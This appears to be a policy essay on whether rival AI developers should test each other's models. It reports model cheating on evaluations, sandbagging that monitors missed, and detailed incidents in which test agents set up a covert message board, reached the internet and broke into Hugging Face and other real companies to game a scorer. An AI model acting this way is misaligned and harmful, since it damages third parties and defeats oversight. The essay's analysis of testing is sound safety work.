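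Hard tests can quickly become too easy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, AISI had tested a pre-release version. But the public learned the result about two weeks after the model went on sale.

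### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks, each of which would take a person between a few minutes and a day. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it found hidden code that described the expected answer, and in others it used its early submissions to extract information about secret tests.

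METR normally counts cheating as failure, which put Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, but with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, because that left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

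METR (2026) didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but based this on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. In effect, the outside test didn't independently answer the most important question.

Cheating had been a much smaller problem seven months earlier. In the test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs, and counting those runs as successes would have raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Rivals would therefore need to agree before testing starts on how to score cheating, or the tester and the developer could reach opposite conclusions from the same runs. They would also need time to read the transcripts.

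### Models that recognise a test

Sol's misbehaviour partly reassured METR because it was easy to see. OpenAI had noticed incidents during internal use and told METR about them, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. That reassurance looks weaker after the break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks later. METR also worried that if later models behaved better in tests, they might only have learned to hide their misconduct. It said that ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which testers don't get in a normal test before release.

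Astra gives some support to that concern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company's staff instructed the model to underperform deliberately, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. Astra was also less likely than Sol to write incriminating statements in its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages there, and judged it better aligned than Sol overall. But in 2025 METR relied on GPT-5's reasoning to decide whether GPT-5 was underperforming, and the same check would be less reliable on Astra.

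AISI considers this the main limitation of its Astra results too, since the model may have behaved differently when it noticed signs of a simulation. This could bias the results in either direction, because a model may attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real, or hold back if it suspects a safety test.

More time would help testers build more convincing simulations, but a rival could build those before it gets access. The extra time matters more after the first results, because the rival can then change the setting and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

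### How many runs fit into two weeks

Long tasks take up a lot of a short test period. Suppose a rival has 50 tasks that would each take a skilled person 16 hours, and it wants the model to attempt each one five times. If the model works at human speed, the 250 attempts would take 4,000 hours, and two weeks contain only 336. The rival would need to run about 12 attempts at once, day and night, which would leave no time for setup or analysis.

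The table gives the number of simultaneous runs for other speeds and shorter periods, counting only attempts that finish. The seven-day column is for a tester that spends half of the two weeks on setup and analysis. The five-day column is for one that has to start again after the ninth day because of a bug like the one in November 2025.

| Speed of the model | 14 days | 7 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
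| Half human speed | 25 | 50 | 84 |
| Human speed | 12 | 25 | 36 |
| Twice human speed | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| Four times human speed | 3 | 6 | 9 |

A tester can't use a model's time horizon to work out which row applies. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon measures how long a person would need for a task, not how long the model runs. Running times also vary a lot between similar models. In the Zero Energy test, the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, close to the human-speed row, but 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. At that slower pace, testers would need about 36 simultaneous runs even if they had the full two weeks.

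A large company could manage the cost. Help Net Security reports a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so 250 similar runs would cost roughly $42,000 or $107,000, respectively.

A more serious obstacle may be the limit on how fast testers can use the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Twelve such runs at once would use about 57 million tokens an hour, or nearly a million a minute. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, outside testers often share a single rate-limited connection and quickly reach the limit. If seven or eight rivals tested at once, as Musk's list of companies implies, the developer would have to provide several times that capacity just before a launch, when it probably wants the same computers for customers.

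Developers can test their own models on a much larger scale than outside testers can. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many subjects, in GPT-5.6. To match that in 14 days, a tester would need about 2,100 chips running continuously. Unlike a small evaluator, Anthropic or Google could spare that many. But they could use their chips only to generate the attacks, because the model they were attacking would still run on OpenAI's computers, at whatever speed OpenAI allowed.

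Good tasks are expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cyber test based on serious software flaws that nobody had published. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the company would be bidding against governments such as Russia's and North Korea's. At those prices, 50 tasks, each using a different flaw, could cost $2.5 million to $5 million, an expense that rival developers could share.

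The developer also has to provide staff to support the testers. Charnock and colleagues note that a longer test lets evaluators design new methods and repeat failed runs, but takes up more of the staff's time and can interfere with the developer's release schedule. With seven or eight rivals testing at once, the staff would get questions from all of them about the same bug in the same week.

### The US government's 30 days

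An order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the American government longer access to some models, for up to 30 days before they are released to other trusted partners. The period was cut from 90 days, according to R&D World (2026). Trusted partners can get a model well before the public does. Anthropic, for instance, had limited Claude Mythos to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, that used it to find flaws in software.

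The review is voluntary, and "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum. A developer that offered the government three days would apparently still meet the order's terms. The order also applies only to models with strong cyber abilities, as measured by a classified test, and leaves the exact definition to the administration. A model whose main danger was biological, or that often deceived its users, might not be covered.

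Musk's proposal is broader in that respect, since he also wants rivals to test whether models help with weapons or deceive. If the government took its full 30 days, rivals could test during the last two weeks without delaying the launch further.

Developers may resist longer reviews because they now release models so often. R&D World cites a tracker in which the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 in 2026. At that pace, a 30-day review would take up more than half the time between releases, and even Musk's two weeks would take up more than a quarter. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that release is the wrong moment to focus on, because a capable misaligned model can cause harm before then, during training or internal tests.

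## Dangers that appeared before release in summer 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a clear example of the early harm Hobbhahn describes. AI agents attacked the company during one of OpenAI's internal tests, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Rivals with a week or two of API access before each launch would probably have missed most of these break-ins.

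### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data sets. The agents that broke into it were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Each agent had to attack a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off, in an environment it believed was sealed.

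About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's report on its inquiry with Redwood Research. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few OpenAI employees used it.

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI described this model as a more capable pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In its technical report a month later, OpenAI said the model was similar in scale to Sol and that it had never intended to release it. The difference matters because Musk's proposal would let rivals test a model that was about to launch but not one that stayed inside the company.

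OpenAI had signs of trouble two months before the attack. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, creating an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both problems around then.

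On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and staff found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the agents' messages were.

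By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had started a new message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR found that about 1,200 of them used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code.

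The agents did all this to cheat on the test. They had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But 533 agents were already established on the board when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in.

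Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, they discovered OpenAI's part in it when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

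METR's account has gaps. The agents' records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. They found that it made mistakes and sometimes judged the agents too charitably. They couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July, so the evidence about the warning signs in May comes only from OpenAI.

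### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking its own cyber tests for similar behaviour. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six of them, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest cases dated from April. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

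Anthropic had described the test as a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the internet available. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

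Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, because the models had good reason to think that nothing they attacked was real. That fairly describes how each incident began, but in all four runs Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, then convinced itself that it wasn't.

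Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Its model, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into another company and changed that company's internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog (2026).

| Developer | Model | When it happened | Who suffered the break-in | Outside firm involved | Disclosed |
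|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Hugging Face and, to a lesser degree, users of two other services | None | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | From April | Three organisations | Irregular | 30 July |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | By early August | One company | Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | Gemini | May | Three companies | Irregular | September |

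Irregular, the security firm that also assessed GPT-6 Astra, was involved in the tests behind the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents. It was also involved in an OpenAI incident, which OpenAI said was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Meta blamed Irregular for the error that gave Meta's model internet access, Reuters (2026) reports. Anthropic instead described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said either company could have caught it by checking the connections or reading the logs more carefully.

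These cases also point to a risk in Musk's proposal. Rivals would run each new model in seven or eight more test environments, and a setup error in any of them could let the model reach the internet. The developer would find it hard to check them all. If a fault in Google's environment allowed an xAI model to attack a hospital, the two companies might well disagree about who was responsible.

Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did, so a rival that tested with those safeguards on would take less risk but also learn less about the model.

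### Harm before rivals would have had access

Musk's period of one or two weeks begins when a developer has a model ready for release. The main model in the Hugging Face attack had no release date, so the period would never have begun.

A second OpenAI case has the same problem. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems. That model belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI had trained it differently. Astra launched on 3 September, so rivals given access two weeks before release would have been testing a different model, starting on 20 August, a month after the incident.

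METR had warned about this kind of gap in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that a check before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys, but that a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves might steal its weights, employees might misuse it, or the model might pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. METR compared developing such models to research on dangerous pathogens, where safety rules apply in the laboratory from the start.

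The Hugging Face case, in which agents did serious damage while trying to pass a test, fits METR's last category. But the agents' goal was more ordinary than those in METR's examples, which included models sabotaging research and gathering human supporters.

METR recommended testing models earlier, at the latest before a company's staff use them widely. In July, though, the harm arose from the test itself, so testing earlier would only help if the test environment was secure. METR also called for better security and internal monitoring, which would have helped more directly. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

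Checks before release can still be useful. METR itself said they were probably necessary, since they can prevent harm by criminals who misuse a public model. Rivals could also have tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack.

METR found in June that Sol often cheated, but OpenAI still ran the model in ExploitGym in July. METR's finding helped people judge whether Sol was safe to release, which is a different question from whether it was safe to run thousands of copies in a cyber test. A rival's warning could also have failed to prevent the July test unless the companies had agreed to apply such warnings to internal tests.

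Musk's proposal could cover internal models if rivals got access to them as soon as a company began using them. Developers would be even less willing to agree to that, because it would reveal their research months before any product appeared.

### What a rival could have reproduced

Even with access to the research model, a rival might not have seen behaviour like this, because it depended on several conditions that an ordinary API test lacks.

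Agents' use of the message board depended partly on having tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer it let them reason, and it gave some of them far more reasoning than its customers can buy.

The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board. Some agents took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a very long time.

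A rival could try to create these conditions, but it would need to run many agents at once, which the usual rate limits would make difficult. OpenAI eventually let METR's investigators use up to 400 million tokens a minute just to analyse what had happened. Twelve simultaneous runs of the Zero Energy test would use less than 1 million a minute.

The normal safeguards would make the behaviour even harder to observe. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. If a model did this in 5% of runs under OpenAI's test conditions, a tester would need about 45 independent runs for a 90% chance of seeing it. If the rate fell to 0.05%, the tester would need about 4,600 runs.

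That comparison may be too pessimistic, because a rival using the API could write its own system prompt and avoid some of the reduction. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research models, and it described some of these experiments as preliminary.

The Anthropic incidents are a better case for rival testing because they didn't depend on many agents. Claude broke into real systems in six runs, using basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. A rival with one connection could build a simulated internet and see whether a model attacks targets outside its task, much as AISI later did with Astra. It could also test cheaply through an API whether a model given an impossible task stops and says so, as OpenAI now trains its models to do.

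Such a test might still need many runs. Six out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, though the rate would have been much higher in the faulty environments alone. The rival would also have had to think of the test before July, at a time when nobody had reported an incident like these.

### Whether regular calls would have helped

Musk also suggested a call every few weeks about safety problems, which might have done more good than early access. The best evidence is how quickly Anthropic found its own incidents once it knew what to look for. It began its review on 23 July and by the next day had identified all three, which had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

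By late May, OpenAI's internal team had seen agents reach the internet from tests that were supposed to be sealed. If OpenAI had mentioned this on a call in early June, Anthropic could have found its April cases about seven weeks sooner, without needing access to OpenAI's models. Google might have discovered in June what Gemini had done in May, and Irregular could have checked its environments for every client.

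A warning might have helped OpenAI too. Calls every three weeks would have given the companies about two chances to talk between 26 May and 8 July, when the agents returned to the internet. METR mentions that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. If someone from another company had described one as a serious problem, OpenAI's staff might have treated their own agents' board as more than a nuisance. This is speculative because there is no sign that any other developer knew of such a case by June.

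The main difficulty is that the people on the call would have had to know about the problem and recognise its importance. Even the OpenAI leaders who dealt with the outage in July weren't clear about what OpenAI's team had seen in May, so it is hard to see how that information would have reached Anthropic. Anthropic had nothing to report in June because it hadn't yet looked. Companies may also hesitate to tell competitors about an incident that could lead to a lawsuit.

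Clear rules about what to report would deal with part of this. The companies could agree to tell one another within a few days whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission, even if no one considers it serious. They could also agree to search their test records regularly for such cases, which Anthropic did only after OpenAI's disclosure. Testing firms that work for several developers would need contracts that allow them to pass on a warning about a fault in their own environments, since a client's confidentiality terms might otherwise prevent it.

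## Why several testers can miss the same danger

A danger that no tester thinks to look for is a shared blind spot. For example, rivals testing Claude in spring 2026 might well not have checked whether it would attack real companies, because nobody had yet reported such a case. Under Musk's plan, the benefit of having seven or eight rival testers depends on how different their blind spots are.

### The arithmetic of adding testers

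Suppose that each tester has a probability p of finding a given danger, and that one tester's failure doesn't change another's chances. All n testers then miss the danger with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one of them finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a model has 100 dangers and five rivals each find 40 of them, so p is 0.4. All five would miss about 8 of the dangers, so together they would find about 92. A sixth rival would find about three more.

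Now suppose that nobody tests for the kinds of danger that make up 30 of the 100. Each rival still finds 40 dangers, but all come from the other 70, so p is 0.571 for those 70 and zero for the rest. The five rivals together find about 69 dangers, and a sixth would add less than one.

The rivals couldn't discover this gap by comparing their results. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by taking two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. They multiply the sizes of the catches and divide by the overlap. Two rivals in the second example would have about 23 dangers in common, so the same method gives 40 × 40 ÷ 23, or about 70 dangers in total. The five rivals would have found 69 between them, so they would think they were almost finished.

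Testers can also miss many dangers without having a complete blind spot, because some dangers are harder to find than others. Suppose every rival has a 70% chance of finding each of 50 dangers and a 10% chance of finding each of the other 50. A single rival still finds 40 on average, but five together find only about 70. It would take 18 rivals to reach the 92 in the first example.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that when testers repeat one method and some faults are harder for it than others, a second tester is more likely to miss a fault if the first tester missed it. This is because a fault that the first tester missed is probably a hard one. Adding testers does eventually uncover the hard dangers, but not dangers that nobody tests for.

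### An experiment with 27 programs

Software engineers had a similar problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a computer compares the results or takes a majority vote. Airbus, for example, used two separately written programs to control the wing flaps of its A310. The method's advocates assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

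In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and checked the answers against another version that had already been through several million tests.

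Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. More than one student made the same geometry mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is either zero or 180 degrees if they do, and these students forgot the 180-degree case.

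Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA who championed the method, and several of his former students argued that the experiment used a casual development process and that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that their critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided, and that programs with different faults can fail on the same input. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs also found that failures weren't independent, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part in that analysis.

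Knight and Leveson seem to have won the argument about independence, but they never claimed that extra versions were useless. On average, groups of three programs failed about 17 times less often than single programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, also found clear evidence of some gain in reliability, but no agreement about its size.

Rival testers have one advantage over these programs, because one rival's warning may be enough, whereas a majority vote works only if most of the programs are right. Even in the worst cases, 19 of the 27 programs gave the right answer. But Knight and Leveson supplied the million cases, while rivals have to work out for themselves what to test. Knight and Leveson suspected that people who write tests tend to overlook the same cases as people who write programs. In a later study of eight programs, Leveson and a colleague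 found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind shared failures.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models can write extra versions of a program cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Developers also use models to write and grade safety tests, as Anthropic did in the 2025 exchange. If each rival has its own model grade the results, a lie that gets past one grader may get past the others.

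*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. This finding is discouraging for a plan to bring together the makers of the best models.

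A more recent paper, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), tested models from three of the companies on Musk's list: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models judged which of two answers was better. They were right 92% of the time on average, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Statisticians can express this overlap as an effective number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation r, the number is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r). The correlation for these three models was 0.56, so they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On a second set of questions, about safety, the correlation was 0.60, and the models' majority vote was right 68% of the time, which was lower than their average accuracy of 71%.

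Adding more models helps less and less. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and the last four models contributed only a tenth of that. People often disagree about these items too, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable minority opinions.

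A model used as a grader can also score similar models too highly. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. In a safety test, the same bias could lead a rival's grader to overlook behaviour that its own company's model also shows.

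But most of this evidence concerns averages and votes, and a safety test needs only one tester to raise a justified alarm. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and a majority vote on 84.3%.

Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and someone would still have to work out which model was right. This is often easier for a safety warning than for a legal question, because the developer can rerun the test and see whether the model attacks the wrong target again. It is harder when the dispute is about whether the model meant to deceive. None of these experiments measured whether models miss the same dangerous behaviour in long records of an agent's work, where the overlap could be larger or smaller.

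Human readers may be a better second check than another company's model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

### What developers have in common

Developers could miss the same dangers partly because they use some of the same published tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had both run StrongREJECT, the set of forbidden questions, on their own models before they tested each other's. A rival that repeats such a test may catch a mistake in the developer's work, but the test will cover the same kinds of danger.

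Developers also work from similar lists of threats. The European Union's code of practice lists four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories should also look for other risks, but a company short of time will probably start with the listed ones. Similar safety policies also steer developers toward the same risks, because tests that inform release decisions tend to get staff and computers first.

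Staff and contractors carry methods from one company to another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk helped found OpenAI before he started xAI. The security firm Irregular has worked on tests for several developers. Experienced staff and contractors bring useful knowledge but may also bring the same idea of what a normal test looks like.

Nobody seems to have measured how much the leading developers' private tests overlap, so the size of the problem is uncertain. The companies could measure the overlap for known dangers by planting faults in a model and recording which companies find each one. They would learn less about the dangers they all overlook, because somebody has to think of a fault before planting it.

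### Where different testers help

The main reply to this argument is that companies with different tools and habits find different problems. In the 2025 exchange, only OpenAI tested for invented facts, and only Anthropic tested for flattery and support for delusions. A year later, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its task, which OpenAI had missed in its own test.

Developers' published policies also differ. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers it formally tracks. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list. Google DeepMind therefore had a reason to develop tests that OpenAI's policy no longer called for, and those tests could have been useful on an OpenAI model. Meta's February 2025 policy covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

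All three policies covered biological weapons, so another rival with a standard test for them would probably add the least. But a company's list of risks is only a rough guide to what its testers will find, because two testers can look for the same danger in different situations, as OpenAI and AISI did with Astra.

Littlewood and colleagues' study shows more precisely how much different methods can help. It used data from an experiment in which students looked for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs. The experimenters had planted eight faults in each program. One group read the code and the other ran tests on it. Only 15% of the readers missed one fault in the second program, compared with 94% of the testers. But 81% of the readers missed another fault, compared with 28% of the testers.

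| Who checks the second program | Share of faults they would miss |
|---|---|
| Two people reading the code | 25.3% |
| Two people running tests | 32.9% |
| One person using each method | 17.9% |

If the two methods failed independently, one person using each would miss 21.7% of the faults. The combination missed fewer because each method was strong where the other was weak. In the first program, using both methods was better than repeating either one, but missed slightly more faults than if the methods had failed independently.

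These results support Musk's idea of using several companies' tests. However, the experimenters chose only faults that either method could find, so the study included no faults that both would miss.

Using different tools also doesn't protect testers from a practical problem that affects all of them. *SoK* (2026) describes the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which seven teams' automated systems spent about 143 hours finding and repairing flaws in the same software. Five teams searched for flaws with both language models and fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs), while the other two relied on fuzzing for the search. One large project needed about a terabyte of disk space and may have crashed two of the systems. Rival testers would have a similar problem if the developer gave them all a faulty checkpoint or its API failed.

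### Finding what nobody tests for

The most direct remedy is to give testers time to explore without a fixed list. In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses and can change their approach as they learn how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this ability to adapt as a key advantage over standard tests. It adds that the choice of testers affects which risks they cover, and that finding nothing doesn't show that the risk is low.

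Exploration can be worthwhile even if it makes each rival look less productive. Suppose each rival in the example with 30 untested dangers spends part of its time exploring. This gives it a 10% chance of finding each of the 30, but lowers its chance of finding each of the other 70 from 57% to 50%. Each rival would find 38 dangers on average instead of 40, but the five together would find about 80 instead of 69. These numbers are again invented, but they suggest that companies shouldn't judge testers only by how many problems they find.

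Testers from other fields could make that exploration more varied. *Organization Matters* (2025), based on interviews with 15 red-teamers, reports that few of them used research on a product's users to decide which harms to look for. A fraud investigator might notice that an agent is creating false identities, and a nurse might notice that a chatbot is encouraging a patient's delusion. Developers already consult specialists in biology and security, whose fields are on most threat lists. People from less obvious fields would be fairly cheap to bring in, but they would need training and would have to keep the model secret.

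Before testing starts, the companies could also compare their plans. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) advises organisations to map their existing work to find gaps. A comparison would reveal any known danger that each company had assumed another was testing for, but exploration would still be necessary to find dangers that none of them had thought of.

For automated grading, Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples with trusted labels to find mistakes that several judges share. They also found that adding five smaller, openly available models to six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the smaller models were much less accurate. On the general questions, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Graders like these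 could help pick out records that a person should read.

Running every company's test harness on every model, as Musk suggested, is better for finding unfamiliar dangers than running a single common harness. If eight companies ran the same harness, the last seven would mostly catch faults that appear in only a few runs, which one tester could do by running the harness more times. Littlewood and colleagues show that if several methods are equally effective, testers should spread their effort evenly among them. If there is time for only two, they should choose the two that differ most.

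A common harness also makes results easier to compare, and engineers have to adapt only one set of software to each new model. Eight harnesses would cause more of the software errors that Anthropic had with OpenAI's models in 2025. A common harness would also let a small developer use tests it couldn't afford to build.

Publishing the harnesses, as Musk wants, could weaken the advantage of having several. It would let developers train on the tests, and it would also encourage companies to copy one another's harnesses, which could gradually become alike. The companies could instead share a common set of tests for known dangers, including past incidents, and keep their newer tests private. The developer could run the common set under an outside evaluator's supervision before the rivals get access, so the rivals would still have their full one or two weeks for their own tests and exploration.

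## What a rival has reason to look for and to report

One worry about Musk's proposal is that each rival would search for a danger in proportion to its exposure, meaning the loss it would itself suffer if the danger came about. A company with good tests may still ignore a danger that would not harm it.

Suppose Google is testing a new xAI model. If the model can break into cloud servers, it could break into Google's. If it causes a disaster, Congress might impose new rules on every developer, including Google. But if it gives xAI's customers bad medical advice, Google loses nothing and may gain some of those customers. And if it attacks a small software project run by volunteers, Google may never hear about it.

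### Dividing ten weeks of work

Say Google has ten tester-weeks, which is five people for two weeks. Going by exposure, it might spend five weeks on attacks against its own systems, three on accidents that would bring regulation on everyone, one on harm to xAI's users and one on harm to bystanders. Assume that w weeks of work find a danger with probability:

1 − e^(−0.5w)

Under this formula, the chance of finding the danger in any given week is 39% if it hasn't already been found. The table compares Google's division of the time with an even split of 2.5 weeks each.

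| Danger | Weeks, by exposure | Chance of finding it | Chance with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Google's own systems | 5 | 92% | 71% |
| An accident that brings regulation on everyone | 3 | 78% | 71% |
| Harm to xAI's users | 1 | 39% | 71% |
| Harm to bystanders | 1 | 39% | 71% |

The fifth week Google spends on its own systems adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of finding an attack on them. Spending that week on bystanders instead would add 24 points to the chance of finding an attack on bystanders. The public would want Google to make that switch, but Google has little reason to.

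More rivals can make up for this neglect. Five companies with the same priorities would together spend five weeks on harm to bystanders, which gives a 92% chance of finding it, provided they don't repeat one another's work. With seven rivals, the chance would be 97%. But adding rivals doesn't help if none of them spends any time on a danger. Unlike with a shared blind spot, the companies may know about such a danger. For example, a model that keeps lonely users talking for hours could be good for business at every company, so none of them would have much reason to test for it.

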